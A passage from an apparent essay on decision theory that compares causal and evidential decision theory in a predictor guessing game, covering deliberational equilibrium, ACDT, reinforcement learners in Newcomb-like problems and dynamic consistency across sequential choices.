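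A milder proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett, grades options by their degree of ratifiability, but it does not give the player a clear reason to leave. In a choice between two options, an option's degree of ratifiability is its value minus the alternative's, both calculated on the supposition that the agent chooses that option. The option with the higher degree is preferable. Each guess scores −1 − 3 = −4 against the other, and −1 − 0 = −1 against leaving. Leaving scores 0 minus whatever the guess seems worth to a player who is sure of leaving. If she considers both predictions equally likely, the guess seems worth 1, so leaving also scores −1 and the two options tie. If the predictor could foresee "leave", the guess would seem worth 3, and leaving would score −3, below the −1 for guessing.

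### Deliberation in small steps

In the reversal argument, the player jumps from one certainty to the opposite one. Brian Skyrms developed a formal model, adopted by Joyce, in which her confidence shifts more gradually. In each cycle, she first works out what each option is worth on her present credences. She then compares these values with the "status quo", the average value of her options weighted by how likely she thinks she is to choose each. She becomes more confident of choosing options worth more than the status quo and less confident of choosing those worth less. She then adjusts her credences about the world to match and begins again. A deliberative equilibrium is a state in which this process leaves her credences unchanged.

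To apply the model to the guessing game, we can set leaving aside for the moment and let *x* be the player's credence that she will say "one". Because the predictor is perfect, *x* is also her credence that the prediction is "one", so *q* = 1 − *x* and the values become:

value of "one" = 3 − 4*x*

value of "zero" = 4*x* − 1

The more confident she is of saying "one", the less it seems worth. Suppose that after each evaluation she changes *x* by *k* times the difference between the two values, where *k* is a positive number that measures how strongly she reacts:

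new *x* = *x* + *k* × (4 − 8*x*)

The only value of *x* that this rule leaves unchanged is 1/2. Whether she gets there depends on *k*, as we can see by subtracting 1/2 from both sides:

new *x* − 1/2 = (1 − 8*k*) × (*x* − 1/2)

Each cycle multiplies her distance from 1/2 by 1 − 8*k*. If *k* lies between 0 and 1/4, this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the distance shrinks towards zero. At *k* = 1/4 the factor is −1, so she swings back and forth for ever. The table follows a player who starts at *x* = 0.9 and stops at 0 or 1 if the formula would take her past either value.

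| *k* | After 1 cycle | After 2 | After 3 | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.516 | 0.503 | Settles at 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.644 | 0.414 | Overshoots, then settles at 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Swings between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Swings between certainties |

The last row corresponds to the reversal argument. The player at *k* = 0.1 has the same evidence, values and opponent as the player in that row, but she settles almost at once, so the endless reversal comes from the size of the player's reactions. CDT doesn't specify *k*. A defender of CDT can reasonably say that someone who has just watched a conclusion overturn itself should stop treating each new conclusion as final.

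Joyce gives another example of a rule, which multiplies the credence in each option by that option's value and divides by the value of the status quo, on a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0. To use this scale in the guessing game, we add 1 to every value. At *x* = 0.9, "one" is then worth 0.4, "zero" is worth 3.6 and the status quo is worth 0.72, so the new credence in "one" is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.72 = 0.5. Under this rule the player reaches equilibrium in one step from any starting point except complete certainty.

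The man in Damascus is in a similar position. *Dicing with death*, a blog post about Arif Ahmed's paper of the same name, concludes that the man's only equilibrium is to be exactly undecided between the two cities.

Small steps don't always lead to equilibrium, though. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes three boxes and a predictor who is right 80% of the time. If it predicted A, it put $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If it predicted B, it put the money in C and the bill in A, and if it predicted C, it put the money in A and the bill in B. Leaning towards A makes B look best, leaning towards B makes C look best, and leaning towards C makes A look best. The equilibrium is a credence of one third in each box. But if the agent changes each credence by a fixed multiple of that box's value, she circles this point and moves slightly further away with every cycle, however small the multiple.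 With credences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, for example, the boxes are worth $0, $7 and −$7, so she shifts from C towards B while her credence in A stays at 0.40. In the guessing game, which has only two options, sufficiently small steps always bring the player to 1/2.

### Leaving at equilibrium

At *x* = 1/2, each guess is worth 1. Leaving is worth 0, so the player still rejects it.

The commenter under Armstrong's post had hoped that Joyce's version of CDT would escape the example, but it does not. A player who starts at *q* = 0.9 thinks that "one" is worth 2.6. Deliberation removes this unfounded confidence, but at equilibrium she still values each guess at 1. That is the lowest value the better guess can ever have, and it is more than she gets by leaving. The same is true of the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, who at equilibrium thinks each box is 50% likely to be full.

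We can also put leaving back into the process. Suppose the player begins with a credence of 1/2 that she will leave and 1/4 for each guess, and thinks both predictions equally likely if she leaves. On the scale that starts at 0, each guess is worth 2 and leaving is worth 1. Under Joyce's example rule, her credence that she will leave falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17, and approaches 0. If she began certain of leaving, the rule would keep her certain, because it cannot raise a credence of 0. That is a quirk of the rule; Joyce holds in general that an agent who regards herself as free, and sees that one option is better than the alternative, should become more confident of taking it.

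Leaving can briefly look attractive during deliberation. The status quo for a player who is choosing between the guesses is 8*x*(1 − *x*) − 1, which is negative when *x* is above about 0.85 or below about 0.15. Someone nearly certain of her guess therefore prefers leaving to what she is about to do. But she prefers the other guess even more, and as she moves towards it, the status quo rises above 0 and she no longer prefers leaving to it.

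The outcome is different in Murder Lesion, where you reach equilibrium when your credence that you have the lesion is 25%. Shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as holding fire, and Joyce concludes that you may do either. Holding fire remains permissible because there is only one risky option, and its value falls as you become more confident of choosing it. The guessing game has two risky options, and whatever makes one look worse makes the other look better. Both would be worth 0 or less only if *q* were at least 3/4 and also at most 1/4, which is impossible. So someone who accepts Joyce's treatment of Murder Lesion because it at least permits holding fire cannot expect it to permit leaving the guessing game.

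The predictor's accuracy makes no difference to this result. If *a* is below 1, the player's credence that the prediction is "one" becomes *ax* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *x*), which is 1/2 when *x* is 1/2. She may settle at a different speed, but she reaches the same equilibrium, where each guess has a value of 1, whether the predictor is right 60% of the time or always. The evidential value of guessing falls from 0.6 to −1 as the accuracy rises from 60% to 100%.

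### Whether regret matters: Arntzenius and Joyce

Frank Arntzenius also makes equilibrium central to his answer to cases like Egan's. According to Joyce, Arntzenius thinks these cases show that CDT is unsatisfactory as it stands and needs an added requirement that a rational person's credences be in equilibrium when she finishes deliberating. Joyce thinks CDT already contains this requirement, since Full Information forbids acting on credences that leave out relevant evidence.

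They also disagree about whether a rational person can foresee that she will regret her decision. Arntzenius holds that she should not be able to, while Joyce holds that she may foresee the regret and choose the act anyway. Joyce's argument depends on whether the regret would be warranted, meaning still appropriate if she knew all the relevant facts about the state of the world. A person at equilibrium in Murder Lesion knows that she will regret shooting if she shoots, but thinks it only 25% likely that the regret would be warranted. He says that her causal expected utilities already account for this possibility, so treating it as a separate objection to shooting would count it twice.

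A perfect predictor makes Joyce's argument harder to accept. At equilibrium the player is 50% confident that the prediction is "one", so Joyce would say there is an even chance that "one" is the guess to regret. Yet she is also certain that if she says "one", the prediction is "one" and her regret is warranted. Joyce relies on the 50% probability and a critic will point to the conditional certainty, which repeats the original disagreement between CDT and EDT. Joyce says that shooting is permissible even in a version of Murder Lesion where someone who decides to shoot should be more than 99.9% confident that she has the lesion. He points out that holding fire almost always means passing up a shot that would have hit.

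Joyce suspects that people favour holding fire because it feels like keeping what they have, which people are often too cautious about giving up. He suggests changing the story so that the despot is on his way to murder ten innocent people, which makes holding fire feel less comfortable. This explanation doesn't apply well to the guessing game, because someone who recommends leaving need not be unusually cautious. She knows that a player who guesses against a perfect predictor will lose.

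Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively sides with Joyce. Arntzenius and David Wallace propose that deliberation should end in a "mixed" decision, but Plommer objects that in many of these cases their proposal depends on calculating expected utility incorrectly. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that deliberation ought to settle on an option, whereas an equilibrium like *x* = 1/2 leaves the agent with a probability for each.

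### Picking a guess that the predictor has foreseen

The player at equilibrium still has to give an answer. Joyce distinguishes choices that an agent can take back from choices that she can't. If she can take her choice back, deciding on "one" makes "zero" look better, and she returns to equilibrium. If she can't, she may "pick", which in Joyce's sense means selecting among equally good options by a process that reflects no reason for preferring any of them. His standard example is tossing a coin and being bound by the result. Picking keeps her from getting stuck like Buridan's ass, which cannot choose between two equally attractive haystacks.

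CDT doesn't require the player to pick by tossing a coin, and a perfect predictor can foresee other ways of picking. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically. He obeys CDT, which rates the tied options equally, and a seller who knows his habit profits from him every time. In the guessing game, a player with the same habit picks "one", the predictor has written "one", and she loses 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who is a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has read. Yudkowsky and Soares point out more generally that a perfect model of a deterministic agent always produces the same act as the agent. Such a model would reproduce the player's deliberation, her arrival at 1/2 and whatever she does next.

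If the player knows that she breaks ties alphabetically, she knows at equilibrium that she is about to say "one". Her credence *x* should then be 1, which takes her out of equilibrium. Full Information requires her to use this evidence, because it is free and bears directly on what her guess would cause. She can stay at 1/2 only if she can't tell how she will pick. The predictor can tell, so it must know something about her that she doesn't.

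Full Information also applies only to freely available evidence, and deliberating to get evidence may do harm. Schwarz imagines a version of Death in Damascus in which Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister is watching and will kill the man at once if he becomes unsure what he will do. He seems better off just picking a city than deliberating until he is unsure, even though neither city is ratifiable. Joyce could reply that the evidence is no longer freely available, so his principle does not require the man to collect it. But the man then needs another way to determine which credences to act on, and Schwarz thinks that decision theory still has to provide one for problems without an equilibrium.

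The guessing game has no penalty for indecision. The player can reach her equilibrium, pick, and lose. If she begins the second round with the same beliefs about the predictor, the same deliberation takes her back to *x* = 1/2, where a guess again looks worth 1.

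## What repeated losses can teach the player

After ten straight losses, the player has good evidence that the predictor knows what she will say. Armstrong claimed that a follower of CDT can never learn this about herself, although she can easily believe that the predictor is perfect at predicting other people. The commenter who blamed the player's picture of the world rather than CDT also objected that a decision theory isn't meant to cover learning, only how to choose given a picture of the world.

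Taken literally, Armstrong's claim is false. Suppose the player initially thinks the predictor is equally likely to be perfect or guessing at random. A perfect predictor matches her every time and a random one matches her half the time, so each loss doubles the odds that it is perfect. After ten losses, the odds are 1,024 to 1. A player who follows CDT can make this calculation and then forecast, with more than 99.9% confidence, that the predictor will match her next guess too.

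But she can't tell from the forecast which word to say. If *q* is still 1/2, the causal value of each guess stays at 1, while the evidential value of guessing falls from 0 at the start to −0.33 after one loss and almost −1 after ten.

Armstrong's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. The player can learn that the predictor is accurate, but under CDT this does not count against guessing. The commenter was right to separate learning from the decision rule. Still, learning more about the prediction can't stop her from guessing, because leaving does not rank best at any value of *q*. As long as she considers only the current round, she will leave under CDT only if she comes to believe that her guess affects the prediction.

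### A player who counts predictions

Suppose a player estimates *q* from how often each prediction has come up. She starts as if she had already seen one of each. In every round she guesses whichever prediction has been rarer, and she says "zero" if the counts are equal. Against a perfect predictor, her first six rounds go as follows:

| Round | Count of "zero" | Count of "one" | *q* | Guess | Causal value of guess | Total after round |
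|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | "zero" | 1.00 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | "one" | 1.67 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | "zero" | 1.00 | −3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | "one" | 1.40 | −4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | "zero" | 1.00 | −5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.57 | "one" | 1.29 | −6 |

She alternates forever. The value in the even rounds gets closer to 1 but never drops below it. After 1,000 rounds she has lost 1,000 units and still values her next guess at 1.

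A more skilled statistician would notice that the predictions alternate, but she would do no better. Whatever method she uses, she works out which prediction is more likely and guesses the opposite. A perfect predictor has foreseen that guess, so her forecast is wrong. If she notices that her forecasts keep failing and reverses them, her guesses reverse too, and the new forecasts also fail. She avoids this failure only at *q* = 1/2, the deliberative equilibrium, where she still prefers guessing to leaving.

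### A player who averages payoffs

Another player ignores the predictions and records the payoffs of each act. She knows from the rules that leaving yields 0. She expects each guess to yield 1 until she has tried it, and after that she expects its average payoff so far.

| Round | Estimate for "zero" | Estimate for "one" | Leaving | Choice | Total after round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | "zero" | −1 |
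| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | "one" | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | leaves | −2 |

How soon she leaves depends on how firmly she holds her initial opinions. If she begins as though each guess had already won 3 once, she needs three losses with each before their averages fall to 0, so she loses a total of 6 before leaving looks as good as guessing. She can also leave too early. Against a predictor that guesses at random, she has a one in four chance of losing her first two rounds. She would then leave without learning that guessing pays 1 per round on average.

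This player probably no longer follows CDT. The rule of repeating whatever has worked well in similar situations is often called the law of effect, and Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that someone who applies it to Newcomb-like problems ends up following EDT. This happens in the guessing game because she averages the payoff of "zero" only over rounds in which she said "zero", so the average approaches what she should expect given that she says it. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9), her average over many games would be about −0.6, which is the evidential value 3 − 4*a*.

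A follower of CDT would also consider what the other guess would have paid in each of the same two rounds, which she knows after each loss. In round 1, "zero" lost 1 and "one" would have won 3. In round 2, "one" lost 1 and "zero" would have won 3. Over both rounds, each guess would have paid an average of (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. So she would value each guess at −1 if she used only the payoffs she received, and at +1 if she also included those she would have received.

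The player who averages payoffs is in effect using "match" and "mismatch" as her states, which CDT does not allow. Schwarz explains in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that EDT requires states whose probabilities do not vary with the act, so EDT allows these states if the predictor is equally accurate about both guesses.

A defender could reply that people ordinarily learn what an act causes by trying it and averaging the results. This works if nothing else influences both the act and the outcome. In the guessing game, the player's character influences her guess, and what the predictor knows about her character influences the prediction. A player who didn't know the rules could reasonably treat her averages as estimates of what guessing causes, and she could leave the game without giving up CDT. A player who knows that her guess doesn't affect the prediction can't interpret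 her averages that way.

Another commenter suggested that a follower of CDT would eventually decide that the predictor was cheating by changing its answer after she spoke. Guessing would then really cause a loss. Let *c* be her credence that the predictor cheats, and suppose that *q* is 1/2 if it does not:

causal value of a guess = *c* × (−1) + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − 2*c*

She leaves if *c* is above 1/2. But a losing streak may never raise *c* that far, because a cheat and an honest perfect predictor both match her every time. Suppose she starts with credences of 90% that the predictor guesses at random, 9% that it is honest and perfect, and 1% that it cheats. After ten losses she has almost ruled out random guessing, but she still thinks honesty is nine times as likely as cheating. So *c* is only about 10%, and she still values each guess at about 0.8.

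### ACDT: learning a link that CDT rules out

In a follow-up post, *ACDT*, Armstrong proposed a modified theory that can learn to leave. CDT evaluates an act by cutting every arrow that leads into the decision in the causal graph. In the guessing game, this removes the link between the player's guess and the prediction that runs through her character. ACDT ("(a)causal decision theory") cuts the same arrows but then considers adding new ones from the decision to any other part of the graph. The agent learns from experience which graph gives the most accurate predictions, then chooses as CDT would in that graph.

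Armstrong says that an ACDT agent will leave the guessing game after a few rounds. He gives no figures, but suppose the agent starts with a credence of 5% in an arrow from its guess to the prediction, and otherwise treats the two as unrelated, with *q* = 1/2. A match is certain if the arrow exists and has a probability of 1/2 if it doesn't, so each loss doubles the odds in favor of the arrow. After four losses, the agent's credence in the arrow is about 46% and a guess is worth about 0.09. After the fifth, its credence is about 63% and a guess is worth about −0.25, so the agent leaves with a total of −5.

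The ACDT agent learns from its losses because it has cut the arrows into its decision. The player who suspected cheating could also explain her losses by supposing that the predictor was honest and understood her character. The ACDT agent has cut the connection through its character, so only the new arrow can explain why it keeps losing.

Armstrong takes no position on whether the arrow runs backwards in time or stands in for something more complicated, such as a predictor. He admits that drawing it may seem gratuitous, but thinks cutting the arrows into the decision was gratuitous too. One commenter doubted that causality is so flexible, and pointed out that an agent could just as well be unsure which decision theory is correct and try several. The objection is persuasive when the agent already knows the rules. If the arrow means that the guess causes the prediction, it is false, and an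 ordinary follower of CDT should reject it however often she loses. If it only means that the graph predicts better, she is choosing partly by correlations that CDT requires her to ignore.

ACDT and EDT can recommend different actions, though. In a problem called XOR blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. Armstrong argues that an ACDT agent with enough experience would learn that its decision is linked to the letter but not to the termites, and would refuse to pay. That experience would need to include cases in which no letter came, because among people who receive one, those who pay never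 have termites.

The agent also learns slowly. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box only after it has tried both options a few times or learned that what happens to similar agents is evidence about its own situation. Armstrong suggests that better starting credences would speed this up. In the guessing game, the agent loses 1 in each round it needs for learning.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

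Reinforcement learning programs learn from rewards, much like the player who averages payoffs. In early simulations reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic versions of these programs learned the action with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proved that such programs do not always learn the best behavior when something in their environment predicts them.

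Bell and colleagues study programs that estimate the reward for each action and come to favor the action with the highest estimate. In their environments, rewards can depend on both the action and the program's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. A predictor there may know that a program says "one" 70% of the time without knowing what it will say next.

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the program still takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. The proof assumes that the program eventually chooses almost only the actions with the highest estimated reward, and that these estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If some other action were better, the program would discover this and move away from the policy.

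In one version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise, and taking both pays 5 more than taking one, whatever the prediction. A program that always takes one box earns 10, and one that always takes both earns 5. If a program nearly always takes one box but occasionally tries both, the predictor knows the policy but doesn't foresee the exceptions, so they pay 15. The program learns from this to take both boxes, the only ratifiable policy, and its reward falls to 5. A program that stops experimenting may stay with one box, because it never discovers that taking both would pay more.

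A learner that averages payoffs can reach either CDT's answer or EDT's, depending on what the predictor foresees. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem in which rewards don't depend separately on the policy. Armstrong's perfect predictor also foresees each guess, so a player who averages payoffs learns that both guesses lose and leaves the game.

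The guessing game would have a different solution if the predictor foresaw only the player's policy. A player who said each word half the time would win half her rounds and earn 1 per round on average. This would be the best policy against such a predictor and the only ratifiable one. A player who normally left would find that her occasional guesses paid well and start guessing more often. If she then favored one word, the predictor would expect it and she would start losing again.

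Bell and colleagues also show that a program may never settle. Every environment in which rewards vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but the program may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of program, called ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best except in a small and shrinking share of experiments, so it cannot settle on an even split.

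Softmax programs choose actions with probabilities that increase smoothly with their estimated rewards, so they can divide their choices among actions. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns a reward of 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The programs reliably found it if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also designed a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, and proved that softmax programs almost surely never settle on a policy in it. When a program gets close to the only ratifiable policy, further learning tends to move it away.

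In some cases even the long-run share of each action may never settle. Bell and colleagues suspect this happens when ε-greedy programs play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies their probabilities, if a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1. In five trial runs the programs kept switching between actions at longer and longer intervals, but Bell and colleagues could not prove that this would continue forever.

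A program can avoid some of these problems by estimating the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work, including Oesterheld's, in which such learners come to choose the policy with the highest evidential value among those they consider. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues also built an agent that evaluates policies, using their worst-case expected reward. In a Newcomb problem with prizes of $10 and $1, it takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is also where EDT switches. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn in that test.

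### Promises that experience does not bear out

The player who counts predictions values her guess at 1 or more in every round and receives −1. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rational learning that rules out this repeated overestimate. Its agent faces a long series of decisions and estimates the reward it will get from each choice. In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.

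The agent must also consider a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may go on rejecting it only if repeated tests have shown that the rewards fall far short of the promises. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent using an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of the agent's choice. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money.

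In a simplified version of the Adversarial Offer, the safe option always pays 1/2, and the risky option would pay 1 only if the agent's program chose the safe option. An agent that takes the risky option therefore gets 0. The hypothesis "take the safe option and expect 1/2" is always accurate, so under the standard the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates must be at least 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate on average, it must also earn that much, which requires taking the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

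The argument also applies to the guessing game if the agent gets a new round each time, even after it leaves. Leaving always pays the promised 0 and guessing against a perfect predictor always pays −1, so the agent learns to leave almost every time. The result doesn't limit how much it may lose before then. Oesterheld and colleagues say their agents generally make the choices EDT recommends in Newcomb-like problems and learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, although the agents are not built to maximise expected utility.

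A follower of CDT can reply that she never expected to receive 1. That number averages over both possible predictions, and she uses it only to compare her options. If someone asks what she expects to receive after she guesses, she can correctly answer −1. So she doesn't overestimate her rewards, but she still guesses even though she expects to lose.

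## Foreseeing later rounds and declining to play

A follower of CDT who expects to lose by guessing can use that expectation when she decides beforehand whether to play, but not when she chooses her guess. CDT may therefore recommend that she decline to play, and even that she pay to avoid playing.

### Paying to avoid a free choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their box sale to two days in the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will pay. The buyer knows all the rules, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

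The buyer would lose nothing if he refused to pay on Monday and bought nothing on Tuesday. But if he follows CDT and knows he will still follow it on Tuesday, he expects to buy a box. At 75% accuracy he would lose $0.25 on average by buying, so he pays the $0.20 on Monday to avoid it and is certain to end up poorer.

In the one-day sale, only a perfect predictor could make the buyer's loss certain. In the Opt-Out version, a predictor with 75% accuracy can. Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra decision before the sale. It would be simpler to let the buyer return the box afterwards for a small fee, since he regrets the purchase as soon as he has made it, but a buyer who foresees that he will return the box may not buy it.

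A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the fee. The seller would rather he didn't, since she expects to make $0.25 from the sale and gets only $0.20 from the fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore trace the loss to the purchase that CDT would recommend on Tuesday.

### Tomorrow's choice as an uncertain event

On Monday the buyer is choosing whether to pay, and Tuesday's purchase is something that will happen later if he doesn't. CDT has him forecast it as he would forecast a stranger's purchase. Suppose he thinks that the seller was equally likely to predict B1 or B2, and that he is equally likely to buy either. If she predicted B1, that box is empty and there is a 75% chance that he will buy it:

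value on Monday of not paying, if she predicted B1 = 0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25

The result is the same if she predicted B2, so not paying is worth −$0.25. On Tuesday he has the same beliefs about the boxes, but now he is choosing between them:

value on Tuesday of buying B1 = 0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50

Only the first calculation uses the correlation between his purchase and the prediction. Both follow CDT, which ignores what an act indicates about the prediction only when the agent is evaluating that act. In a single round of the guessing game against a perfect predictor, the player would likewise pay any fee below 1 to avoid being asked for a guess, even though she could leave for free once asked.

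Spencer uses the same feature of CDT in an example called Two Rooms. An agent gets $35 if she enters Room 1, and if she enters Room 2, she faces the Frustrater, with its two boxes and its envelope containing $40. An agent who knows that she always follows CDT expects to take a box in Room 2, and if the predictor is nearly perfect, that box is almost certainly empty. She therefore values Room 2 at about $0 and takes the $35, although she could have got $40 for certain by taking the envelope in Room 2.

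Spencer thinks this preference violates a principle. A rational agent should prefer to face one decision rather than another if the first includes an option that she knows would yield a particular sum and every option in the second would yield less. The principle rests on the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. It doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly. Someone who knows that he orders the worst dish on every long menu can sensibly prefer a restaurant with a short one. But defenders of CDT hold that its followers choose well, so they can't excuse the preference this way. Like Oesterheld and Conitzer, Spencer finds nothing wrong with the agent's first decision, given what she expects to do next. He blames her disposition to take a box.

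### Whether Monday and Tuesday may disagree

A defender of CDT may reply that people see a choice differently at different times, so we shouldn't expect their decisions to be consistent. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to take one box before the predictor observes the agent, and paying to do so if necessary, but it recommends taking both boxes afterwards. Most decision theorists don't think this refutes CDT. If both boxes are transparent, EDT similarly recommends committing to take one box before the agent sees the contents, and taking both afterwards.

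Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that something happens in between in both of these cases. The follower of CDT loses her influence over what is in the box, and the follower of EDT sees what is in it. Nothing comparable happens to their buyer between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and he learns nothing about it overnight. They also point out that people who defend inconsistency over time often argue that it can't lead to a guaranteed loss, but here it does. Still, they urge caution about judging a theory by a series of decisions, and add that anyone who rejects all such tests must still deal with the one-day sale.

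A guaranteed loss over two decisions does not always show that either decision was irrational. Spencer, who rejects CDT, gives an example adapted from Arif Ahmed. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if the predictor expected her to take both. Before opening the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

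| | Predicted opaque box alone | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box alone, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

Once she has taken her boxes, she should bet that the predictor was right, because it is right more than 75% of the time. Suppose she foresees this bet and considers the two predictions equally likely. Under CDT, taking the opaque box alone is then worth −$25 and taking both is worth −$15. She takes both, bets "right" and loses $15 for certain, although she could have gained $25 for certain by following the second row of the table.

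Spencer thinks both of the agent's choices are rational. Her later self knows which boxes she took, and so has evidence her earlier self lacked about the prediction, which leads the two selves to value the same plans differently. He compares them to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom does better by one choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both chose differently.

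He doesn't think this excuse applies in Two Rooms. If the agent considers the two boxes equally likely to hold the $100, both of her selves value entering Room 2 and taking box A at $50, and both value Room 1 at $35. The buyer's selves also agree, since on both Monday and Tuesday the buyer assigns a value of $0.50 to the plan of not paying and then buying B1.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defends CDT against a similar example of Ahmed's. He argues that an agent controls only what she does now, so she should treat her later acts like another agent's. It doesn't matter that a plan would work out better if she can't carry out its later part now. By this reasoning, the buyer on Monday can accept that the plan to buy B1 is worth $0.50 and still pay the fee, because he cannot choose the plan. He can only leave the purchase to Tuesday, when he will probably pick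 the empty box. Schwarz's argument explains well why the buyer pays the fee, but it does less to defend the purchase, because on Tuesday the buyer fully controls whether to buy.

### A buyer who stays undecided

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that the buyer should expect to make that purchase. On the version of CDT he prefers, an agent may choose only a ratifiable option. The buyer has none, so he should remain undecided on Tuesday, and something other than a rational choice settles what he does. If the seller can't foresee the result, each box the buyer might end up with is worth $0.50 on average. He then has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing.

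If the seller can predict how the buyer's indecision will end, there is no stable state of indecision either. Schwarz says that not buying still seems intuitively better than buying, in which case the buyer has no reason to pay the fee. But he also considers the view that rationality neither requires nor forbids any option here. On that view, a buyer who for some reason expects to buy a box should pay the $0.20. Schwarz is not sure how bad that would be, but he denies that CDT permits the two choices that lead to the loss.

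In the guessing game, the perfect predictor foresees the guess itself, however the player arrives at it, so only the second half of this reply applies. Whatever the buyer's credences, buying some box has a higher causal value than declining, so the intuition that not buying is better does not come from the causal values. Schwarz's version of CDT does not approve the purchase, but it also gives the buyer no causal reason to decline.

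Gallow adds a second stage to his three-box problem that makes the difficulty worse. The agent takes box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the order A, B, C, A. As before, the predictor leaves one box empty, puts $100 in the next and puts the bill in the one after that, but the empty box is now the one it expects her to end up with. If she is holding A and is about to swap, the predictor expected B, so A contains the bill and B is empty. Swapping costs her $60, but keeping A would cost her $100. If she is about to keep A, it is empty and B contains $100, so swapping would gain her $40. CDT therefore recommends swapping, whichever she expects to do.

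If the predictor is perfect, she pays $60 and ends up with an empty box that she could have taken for nothing at the start. Schwarz compares her loss to that of people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor gives worse boxes to people who will swap. Box A is empty if the person holding it will keep it, and contains a bill if they will swap it. He still finds it odd to pay for the swap, and in an earlier exchange with Gallow he called the case worrying.

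How consistent a follower of CDT is over time also depends on the version of the theory. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz considers a version that permits every plan that has the highest causal value once the agent is certain of following it. He proves that if this version permits a plan at the start, it still permits the rest of the plan after the agent carries out the first steps. The proof assumes that the agent's basic desires stay the same and that she learns nothing relevant about the world between choices.

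The version he prefers permits only the best of these plans, and an agent who follows it may abandon her plan halfway. In one of his examples, an agent may press either, both or neither of two buttons, one after the other, and a predictor has foreseen what she will do. If it predicted that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If it predicted anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. Pressing both is the only stable plan at the start, because someone sure of pressing only the first button would rather press neither. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes stable too. Stopping is worth $12 and pressing both is worth $10, so she abandons her plan to press both.

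Schwarz's proof does not help the player in the guessing game, because she has no stable plan. If she is certain of leaving at once, some plan to guess once and then leave is worth at least 1. If she is certain of guessing "zero" and then leaving, she would rather guess "one" and then leave.

### A hundred rounds for real money

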